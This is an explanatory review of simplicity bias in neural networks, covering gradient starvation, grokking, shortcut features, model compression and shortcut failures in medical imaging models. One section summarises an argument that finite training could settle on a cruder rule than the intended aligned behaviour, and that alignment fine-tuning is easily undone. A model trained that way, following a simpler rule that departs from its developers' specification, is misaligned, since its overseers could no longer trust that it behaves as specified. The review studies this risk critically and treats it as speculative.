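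*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect in a simplified setting, where one feature is present in every example of a class and another only in some. The more frequent feature used up the gradient and slowed the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed that a small change in the data can produce this effect. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved, interlocking groups of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Neither longer training nor a different optimiser, a different architecture or any of several standard penalties, including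 weight decay, restored the curved boundary.

They also proved a version of this. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the data and $z_2$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{d z_2}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening the first makes the network respond less to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues show that this happens in a two-class problem when two features overlap slightly and the first is the stronger. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks whose internal features hardly change in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov study the opposite case, in which training starts from very small weights and the features change a great deal. So theory predicts that training will favour a few features in both settings, but no single theorem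 covers a realistic network from start to finish.

Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs restored the curved boundary. The penalty limits how large the margins grow, so every example continues to contribute to training. This result is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

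### Weight decay and grokking

Engineers often add an explicit preference for small parameters. Weight decay adds $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\|\theta\|$ is the parameter norm, so each step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}).$$

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step unless fitting the data offsets the shrinkage. With $\eta\beta = 0.0001$, a parameter that no longer affects the loss falls to about 37% of its size in 10,000 steps. Bantzis and colleagues note that in very deep ReLU networks, weight decay is associated with a bottleneck in which nearly all the layers share the same low rank.

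Weight decay is not the main source of simplicity bias. The experiments on random networks showed a strong bias without any training, and Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that networks generalise well without such penalties. But weight decay may matter a great deal once a network fits its training data, because the loss then gives little guidance.

Grokking is the clearest case of a network simplifying a solution it already has. In addition modulo 27, for example, the network must add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 27. It trains on some of the 729 possible sums. At first it gets all the training sums right and most of the others wrong, which means it has memorised the training sums. Much later, often after thousands more steps, it begins to get the unseen sums right too. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear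 Regression Transformers*, recount that Power and colleagues reported this pattern in 2022 in transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and that Nanda and colleagues later found an internal procedure for addition in such a network. The network had replaced its memorised answers with a compact rule that had about the same training loss.

A common explanation is that weight decay gradually favours a rule over a memorised list of answers, because both fit the training data but only the list needs additional parameters for every problem. This can't fully explain the switch to a rule, however. In the network that Zhang and colleagues followed as it learned division modulo 97, the parameter norm rose throughout, so shrinking parameters did not cause the switch there.

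In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking to a mismatch between the task and the architecture. The table of answers for modular addition forms repeating stripes, very unlike the smooth functions that ReLU networks favour. The researchers replaced ReLU with an activation function learned for the task, which resembled a sine wave. The delay in generalising almost disappeared, and the network learned addition modulo 27 about ten times faster. Some of the altered networks later began to overfit, which the researchers could not explain.

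Parity, the hard case from the previous section, is addition modulo 2. Modular addition in general also has a very short program but an output that changes abruptly with the input. In grokking, the network eventually learns a solution that is simple in the sense of having a short description. It takes so long because, for a ReLU network, that solution is not simple in the sense that matters for gradient descent. If training always went straight to the simplest solution, we would not expect a long period of memorising first.

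### From a general solution to a memorised one

Training can also go the other way. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of examples from a hidden linear rule. Each example paired eight random numbers $x$ with an answer $y$, which was a weighted sum of the eight plus noise. The weights were the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer had to work them out from the earlier examples to predict the next answer. For each sequence, the researchers either drew the weights from a fixed list of $M$ possibilities, with $M$ between 1 and 32,768, or generated new ones.

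A transformer can solve this problem in two ways. It can estimate the weights from scratch by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any weights. Or it can memorise the $M$ sets of weights and identify which best fits the examples so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training sequences, because the true weights are always among those it memorised, but it fails on new weights.

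With up to 128 sets of weights, the transformers ended up memorising, and with 362 or more they ended up with the general method. Between 16 and 128, they first came close to the general method, and their errors on new weights fell. Then they memorised the list instead, and the errors rose again. Stopping training earlier would have produced a simpler model that generalised better.

Carroll and colleagues explain the change with the trade-off between loss and complexity described in the previous section. In Bayesian statistics, the cost of a solution after $n$ examples is approximately

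$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose that memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but has a $\lambda$ that is 20 higher. The general method then has the lower cost up to about 20,000 examples and memorising has the lower cost afterwards. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, as it might be with a longer list, the change comes at about 43,000. To test the explanation, the researchers estimated $\lambda$ for the trained networks. For the memorising solution it rose with $M$ and overtook that of the general method at about the point where the reversals began.

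The explanation has gaps. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown that gradient descent follows it. The formula also implies that memorising should always replace the general method eventually, but with 362 or more sets of weights it never did. The estimates of $\lambda$ for memorising levelled off above $M = 32$ when they should have kept rising, possibly because the trained transformers had not fully memorised the longer lists. The basic formula also doesn't account for grokking, in which complexity falls while the loss stays the same. Carroll and colleagues say that the theory can explain this only by including smaller terms, which they left out.

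Still, the network's first solution was simpler and worked better on new tasks, and further training replaced it because a more complicated solution fit the training data better. Simplicity bias describes what a network learns with a given amount of data and training, and the same network may learn a less simple solution later.

### Architecture, optimiser and data

Whether simplicity bias comes from the architecture or the optimiser matters because people can change either. The best evidence for the architecture comes from Teney and colleagues. They applied the method that had removed grokking to more than 20 datasets. An inner loop trained a small network with a fixed activation function. An outer loop then adjusted the shape of that function, a chain of about 50 straight segments, to improve accuracy on data the inner loop had not used. If ReLU's simplicity bias suited a task, this search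 should have improved little on ReLU.

For image classification, the search started from ReLU and found only a slightly smoother version that engineers already use widely. When the network instead had to treat the same images as a regression problem and output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, the learned activation functions were irregular. Networks that used them computed more complex functions and were clearly more accurate.

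Results on tables of real-world data were mixed. In such data, a small change in an input, such as from one day of the week to the next, can come with an abrupt change in the answer. On the 16 tables tested, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. But on some tables the most accurate networks were simple ones, and ReLU did quite well there. The researchers also trained networks on pictures in which either half was enough to determine the answer. Changing the activation function changed which half the network relied on, although with long enough training the network came to rely mainly on the simpler half.

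Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias results from design choices and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. Their experiments support this, because changing only the activation function changed the bias. But the optimiser can still contribute. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent found better solutions than random search. Starvation depends on the loss function, and the clustering of hidden units depends on small starting weights. The division between design choices and the optimiser is also somewhat artificial, because the spread of the starting weights, which strongly affected Mingard and colleagues' results, is part of the training recipe but has its effect before training begins.

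The architecture seems to have the most influence on which functions are easy to reach, and the optimiser influences which of them the network finds and in what order. Whether an easy function is good enough depends on the data. Carroll and colleagues kept the architecture and optimiser of their transformers the same, and whether the general solution lasted depended only on the length of the list.

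### What researchers have shown in large transformers

The table shows how large the tested systems were.

| Finding | Largest system tested |
|---|---|
| Random settings tend to give simple functions (Valle Pérez and colleagues) | four-layer image network, 1,000 photographs |
| A weaker bias goes with worse generalisation (Mingard and colleagues) | fully connected networks, up to 5,000 training photographs |
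| Gradient descent does better than random fits (Pakman and colleagues) | 151,862 two-valued parameters, 600 images |
| Low-order statistics come first (Belrose and colleagues) | language models with 12 billion parameters |
| A general solution gives way to memorising (Carroll and colleagues) | transformers with 2.65 million parameters |
| The activation function changes the bias (Teney and colleagues) | small fully connected networks |

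Only the result about the order of learning comes from language models with billions of parameters. It held across a range of sizes, and training the smaller models with different random seeds gave nearly the same curves. But it concerns token frequencies in the first few hundred steps of training, and the larger models later learned far more, so it doesn't show which of two adequate rules a finished model will use. Urdshals and colleagues measured the complexity of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they did not compare rival solutions either.

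The volume argument is hard to apply to these models even in principle. In the experiments above, it concerns the choice among functions that fit the training data perfectly. A language model never predicts its training text perfectly, because text is partly unpredictable, so a more complicated rule could always reduce its loss further. The trade-off between loss and description length is a better guide, and it allows for much complexity when the model learns from trillions of words.

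Gradient starvation might carry over more easily to language models because they train on a many-class version of the same loss. When a model already predicts a token confidently from an easy cue, that token gives little signal for learning a harder cue. But the proof does not cover transformers, and none of these experiments measured starvation in a language model. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases of the optimiser that go beyond the simplicity of random networks. If they are right, the best-understood part of simplicity bias may explain why large models generalise at all, but not which rules they learn.

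## When the simple solution is the wrong one

The argument's second claim is that the simplest adequate solution is sometimes not the intended one. This is hard to test on ordinary data because nobody can list all the rules that would fit a set of photographs, let alone rank them by simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by building datasets in which each of several features was enough to determine the answer, but the rules for using them differed in complexity.

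### Ignoring 49 features out of 50

Each example in one of these datasets was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class, but a rule based on one of them needed four thresholds, because its range consisted of five bands, or slabs, that alternated between the classes. The researchers then rotated the data so that the network did not receive the first number as a separate input.

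To test which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that the values stayed realistic but no longer matched the classes. They then measured how well the network's outputs ranked one class above the other, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. The score fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the easy feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled all 49 harder features.

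Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. So did four standard image networks, tested on pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. The image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues' penalty on polynomial degree failed on the same kind of picture.

The networks could have learned the harder features. When the researchers removed the easy number from the data, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. One of the image networks scored 95.4% on the vehicles alone. Adding more of the harder features didn't help, since a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on one easy feature and ignored 249 harder ones. Shuffling the harder features made nearly all the evidence random, but the spread of the network's outputs barely changed, so it was about as confident as before.

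Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, one input separated the classes with a single threshold, another needed two thresholds, and many others were pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the easy input were larger than those on the harder one by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. This holds even if the easy input separates the classes by a much narrower gap.

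In these datasets the easy feature was always right, so relying on it didn't reduce accuracy until the researchers shuffled it. In another experiment, they made the easy feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The other features now had seven slabs each and were still perfectly reliable. Even with the best of many settings of the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, the networks scored only 94% to 95% on new examples, and 50% when the easy feature was shuffled. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions to the easy rule instead of learning a rule without exceptions.

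The networks did not learn the better rule even though it was more accurate. This differs from the two kinds of failure that D'Amour and colleagues describe, in which the misleading cue contains information that the better features lack, or the better rule only ties with the cue. But the result comes from artificial data with cleanly separated features. Shah and colleagues offer the wider lesson as a conjecture, and their hypothesis that spurious features tend to be the simple ones cannot be tested on these datasets.

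### The price of a better rule

If training balances simplicity against accuracy, there should be an amount of data at which the better rule becomes worth its complexity. Marty and colleagues calculate that amount from the length of a two-part message, which contains a rule and then the labels of $N$ examples encoded with its help. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the expected length is

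$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule $p$, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label because the rule predicts less well than the best possible one. An ideal learner picks the rule with the shortest total.

As an invented example, suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and costs 0.10 extra bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,200 bits and costs 0.01. With 1,000 examples the totals are 300 bits for the shortcut and 1,210 for the intended rule. With 100,000 they are 10,200 and 2,200. The preference switches at

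$$N = \frac{1200 - 200}{0.10 - 0.01} \approx 11{,}100.$$

But suppose the shortcut predicts every training label perfectly. Its total is then 200 bits however many examples there are, while the total for the intended rule is always at least 1,200. More data of the same kind, even a million more photographs of gulls in front of water, will never make the learner switch from using the water to using the gull.

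The learner needs to see exceptions to the shortcut before it switches to the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. If the shortcut fails on 1% of examples, it requires about 0.08 extra bits per label, so the learner switches after about 12,400 examples, about 124 of which are exceptions. If the shortcut fails on 0.1%, the learner switches only after about 87,700 examples, about 88 of which are exceptions. The required dataset grows sevenfold, but the number of exceptions stays at around a hundred.

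Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the easy feature, even though it was wrong in 5% of cases. It leaves one bit unknown in a tenth of the examples, so describing the labels with it requires 0.1 extra bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 examples they list for their seven-slab data. The slab rule needs six thresholds instead of one, which a programmer could describe with far fewer than 4,000 extra bits. An ideal learner that measured simplicity by program length would therefore have chosen the slabs.

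Marty and colleagues measure description length in a way that depends on the network. They train a network on data in which only one feature is informative, using larger and larger training sets, and test each version on examples it has not yet seen. The description length is roughly the sum

$$L(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (b_i - b_i^{*}),$$

where $b_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode label $i$ with a network trained only on the earlier examples, and $b_i^{*}$ is the number needed with the final network. A rule is simple on this measure if the network learns it from few examples. The slab rule could cost more than 4,000 bits if the network needs many thousands of examples to learn it, and the two sets of results would then agree. Nobody seems to have done this calculation for the slabs.

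### More data in both directions

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues adapted Colored MNIST, a standard set of tinted handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was below five. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour, red or green, did so for 75% of the images. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

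The researchers varied how reliable each cue was and how hard it was to learn, then compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted the networks would switch cues with the size at which they did. The correlation was 0.976. Some agreement is expected because both numbers come from the same kind of network. But the prediction used networks trained on one cue at a time, and it still worked for networks that had to choose between cues. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a rule can use a bit of both cues.

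Another version of the test reversed the roles. The researchers gave 15% of the images the wrong label, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. The images came from two environments in which red and green had opposite meanings, so colour alone was useless. But the rightmost column of pixels in each image contained one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify the environment, interpret the colour accordingly and predict every label, including the wrong ones, but it would fail on images with new patterns.

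When trained on a moderate number of images, the networks relied mainly on the shape, which was the intended rule. When trained on more, they learned the patterns and largely abandoned the shape. When the researchers increased the number of patterns, the networks needed more images before they made this switch. The wrong solution here was the complicated one, and a preference for simplicity delayed it. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a model more reliable.

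They also suggest that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large and varied collection of data, reduces the extra bits needed to use complex rules. A model that can already recognise birds needs few extra bits to use a rule about them. If so, large pretrained models may need far fewer exceptions than a small network trained from scratch. Pretraining could also reduce the extra bits needed to use intricate but unreliable cues, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger. The method requires training a new network for every point on a curve, so the researchers used only networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

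### When the less accurate solution wins

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reach a similar trade-off from Bayesian statistics and apply it to AI systems meant to follow human values. In Bayesian inference, the posterior probability of a parameter setting combines how plausible the setting was before seeing the data with how well it fits the data. The posterior probability of a region of settings depends on both how well its settings fit the data and how large the region is.

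Take a simple solution $u$ and a more complex but more accurate solution $v$. Write $\ell$ for a solution's average loss and $\lambda$ for its local learning coefficient. After $n$ examples, the negative logarithm of the probability of the region around a solution is, up to a constant, approximately the cost $n\,\ell + \lambda\ln n$ from the previous section. Subtracting the cost of $u$ from the cost of $v$ gives the log-odds of the simple solution:

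$$\ln\frac{P(u)}{P(v)} \approx (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\ln n - n\,(\ell_u - \ell_v).$$

The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\lambda_v - \lambda_u}{\ell_u - \ell_v}.$$

Suppose the gap in complexity is 50 and the gap in loss is 0.01, so the right-hand side is 5,000. At $n = 10{,}000$, the simple solution gains about 460 from its simplicity and loses 100 from its worse fit. At $n = 100{,}000$, it gains 576 and loses 1,000. The two amounts are equal at about $n = 54{,}500$.

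The gap in loss may be very small if the simple solution goes wrong only in unusual situations. With a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the simple solution stays ahead until about 670,000 examples, and with no gap it always stays ahead. This underlies the paper's concern about human values. Developers might write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together pick out one ideal way for a model to behave. That behaviour may require many special rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, while a cruder, much simpler rule could comply on most training examples. Training on finite data might then produce the cruder rule, even if the ideal behaviour has the lowest loss.

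The inequality is a result about Bayesian inference with large $n$, and it leaves out smaller terms. Applying it to gradient descent requires the paper's stated assumption that longer training acts like more data, so that a network moves through the same sequence of solutions as the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this with Carroll and colleagues' transformers, which approached a simpler solution before a more complex one. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution worked better on new tasks, so the result is evidence that simpler solutions come first but not that they are the undesirable ones.

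The extension to human values is more speculative. Nobody has identified an "aligned" and a "misaligned" solution in a language model and measured the two gaps, and the numbers 50 and 0.01 are invented. It is also unclear which solution would be more complex. A model pretrained on human writing has already learned a great deal about what people value, so following the specification might take little additional complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find it surprising how well further training turns text predictors into assistants, but they doubt that the changes are deep, because other researchers have easily undone them. They describe one way training could go wrong even with a perfect specification, but do not estimate how likely this is.

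### What compressed models lose

The same paper also suggests that compressing a trained model will make the problem worse, a claim that is easier to check. Developers often compress models so that they can run on phones or robots. Pruning sets many of a model's parameters to zero, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect such methods to trade some performance for lower complexity. If they are right, a compressed model should keep its simple rules and lose the exceptions. This test is indirect, because a network with fewer parameters does not necessarily compute a simpler function.

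Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks for each setting to separate the effect of pruning from chance. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the loss was uneven. In 637 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. For about 10% of the test images, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the full networks.

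Even the full networks got only about 40% of a sample of these images right. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar things, such as a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other distortions. These results fit the idea that pruned networks lose the exceptions first. But participants also judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the information the networks lost was not useful.

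Quantisation affected far fewer classes. Its most aggressive form, which stored the parameters as eight-bit integers, affected 119, and its mildest form, which barely changed the accuracy, affected 58. The researchers counted a class as affected if the result had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes should qualify even if quantisation had no real effect.

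These experiments show that pruned networks lose accuracy on difficult cases, but not that they rely more on shortcuts. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this directly in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021). They pruned BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters, while training it on three tasks, and then used test sets on which the usual shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to judge that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed 60% of the parameters. Two of the tasks have two of these test sets each.

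| Task | Ordinary test | Tests on which shortcuts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.2% → 83.4% | 59.8% → 52.8% |
| Does the evidence support a claim? | 86.2% → 86.3% | 58.9% → 56.9%; 64.5% → 63.3% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.9% → 90.2% | 48.9% → 45.9%; 34.7% → 31.8% |

Pruning hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary tests but lowered it on the harder tests for all three tasks. Accuracy on the harder tests fell almost to chance on the first task, but by only one to three percentage points on the other two. The full model was already poor at all the harder tests, so pruning mostly made an existing weakness worse.

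Some of this drop may come from the model's smaller size rather than from compression itself. Du and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. On the harder test for the first task, a distilled model with 66 million parameters scored 51.2%, while a model of the same size trained from scratch, without imitation, scored 52.2%. They conclude that compression itself makes models less robust, and the distilled models were slightly worse on average, but most of the drop appears in both kinds of model.

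Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, found that compressing a model can either lower or raise its accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. They tested 18 compression methods and settings on BERT. Compression usually lowered worst-group accuracy on sentence pairs and on US Supreme Court opinions. But when the task was to classify online comments as toxic or neutral, most compressed models did better than the full one on the worst group, including one with only 4 million parameters. Gee and colleagues suspect that the full model overfits these comments and that a smaller one has less room to do so. If so, the wrong solution here is the complicated one, as with Marty and colleagues' random patterns.

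Quantisation can have good and bad effects in the same model. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten image-and-text models, including several versions of CLIP. Quantisation often made the models' confidence more accurate and made them more robust to noise, but it also increased their reliance on spurious features. Their explanation is that rounding masks fine detail and leaves the coarse features. Coarse features survive noise well, but they can include spurious ones such as an image's background.

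The main evidence for chatbots comes from *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), which tested three models on questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. Each question came with a passage that did not contain the answer, so the right response was always that one could not tell. When a widely used method removed half of Mistral-7B's parameters, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%, so a loss of ability alone does not explain the increase.

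The other two models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, gave almost exactly as many stereotyped answers as before, although they had become clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. With 70% of the parameters removed, between 33% and 41% of each model's answers were stereotyped. Rath and Maliakkal emphasise that about half of the questions on which a model had shown no bias before now drew at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts. A model guessing at random each time would do this on 87% of questions, so with 70% removed the models may largely have been guessing. Only Mistral-7B, with 50% of its parameters removed, clearly gave more stereotyped answers while remaining fluent, and the experiment did not establish that the stereotype was the simpler answer.

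The link between compression and shortcuts may also depend on how developers train a model. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that taking larger steps in gradient descent can produce networks that are both easier to compress and less dependent on spurious features.

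## Shortcuts found in medical, hiring and other predictive systems

Researchers planted most of the misleading cues discussed so far. Hospitals and employers build predictive models from records that weren't designed as tests, and some of these models have become standard examples of AI going wrong. These examples differ a lot in what they prove, depending on whether the system was in real use, whether anyone showed that an easy cue drove its outputs, and whether documented harm followed.

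Of three kinds of mistake in these systems, only learned shortcuts might be caused by simplicity bias. In a learned shortcut, the developers chose the right target, but the model learned an unintended way to get the right answers in training. With a wrong target, the developers trained the model to predict something other than what they cared about, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's health. With biased records, the training data contain unfair past decisions, and an accurate model reproduces them. A model with no tendency to learn simple rules would still make the last two kinds of mistake, and making it more accurate would not help.

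The best-known story of this kind is about an army network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs but had learned something irrelevant, such as the time of day. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's origins, this probably never happened. A 1992 text quoted in *Detecting Tanks* already calls the story a legend, so the story can't count as evidence.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

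In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

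A less accurate system in the same project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25% of them would die at home but only 5% in intensive care. If they all go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5%, less than half the 11% for all patients in one of the project's datasets. A hospital that used a perfect model of these records to decide whom to send home would therefore send asthmatics home first.

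The researchers assumed, without checking, that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, because the simpler models had. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they could not read the networks to look for other rules of this kind, so they chose logistic regression for the planned work with patients. Caruana later recalled in a talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the network had done well on test data. The test could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care.

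Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients two decades later with a model that people can read but that is more flexible than logistic regression. It has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $y$ is the outcome, each $f_j$ is a curve for one of the 46 patient features, each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features, and $g$ converts a probability to a scale on which the terms add up. Anyone can plot the curve for asthma and see which way it points. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, and it contained the same asthma rule. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as reducing the risk, perhaps for similar reasons. A doctor can delete or redraw such a term without retraining the rest.

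The asthma rule, often described as a shortcut, is closer to a case of predicting the wrong target. The models predicted patients' risk of death given the care they had received, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without that care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the same model works well for health insurers and needs repair only before it guides treatment. The rule can also be explained without simplicity bias. Asthma helped predict who died in these records, so any method trained for accuracy on them could benefit from using it.

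Another term in the model lowered the risk score of patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The model was in effect using the doctors' judgment as a predictor, a cue that also appears in the sepsis case below.

### X-rays that identify the hospital

The clearest evidence of a learned shortcut in medical images comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues' *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

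Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the combined test. The network could easily have learned such a rule, since a separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

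This shows that the hospital was easy to recognise, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
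|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored better on images from the training hospitals, while its Indiana scores were lower than with equal rates. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and the uncertainty ranges for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The rise at the training hospitals is much better established and has no obvious cause other than the hospital cue.

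In the original experiment, the shortcut mainly inflated the network's score on X-rays from the two hospital systems it was trained on, where its AUC was 0.931. When it was tested within one system at a time, so that recognizing the system couldn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its 0.815 in Indiana was therefore about as good as its real ability to read X-rays. Networks trained at only one of the two systems did worse in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 would have been misled about its performance, even though training on mixed data had not made it worse.

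Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, another network could tell X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by eye.

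Zech and colleagues also point to a cue that would work at every hospital. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung already show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network could learn to find the tube, which is much more obvious than the collapse, and pass tests at any hospital. It might then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

The screening task was simulated, and no hospital used the model on patients. The hospital cue also carried information that the lungs did not, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that this kind of failure doesn't require simplicity bias.

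### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt typical examples in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like the original researchers, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positives came from an online collection that included figures cropped from scientific papers, and the 112,120 negatives came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore separated the positives from the negatives perfectly.

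The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then reversed the test by training networks on the Spanish images, where both groups came from one region and one research team had published them. These networks also performed well on images from their own source and poorly on images from elsewhere. A smaller network and a logistic regression had the same gap, so it did not depend on model size.

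To find the cues, the researchers mapped which parts of an image most affected the network's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, added arrows, and the edges of the picture. To check these findings, the researchers edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the lettering between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell nearly 300-fold for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size seldom had such an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-positive images, raised the estimated odds about 700-fold.

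This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because it shows what happens when the cue changes and the lungs stay the same. The experiment also showed that models can recognise some cues, such as whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front or back, equally well at a new hospital. Some of the performance the models kept in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease.

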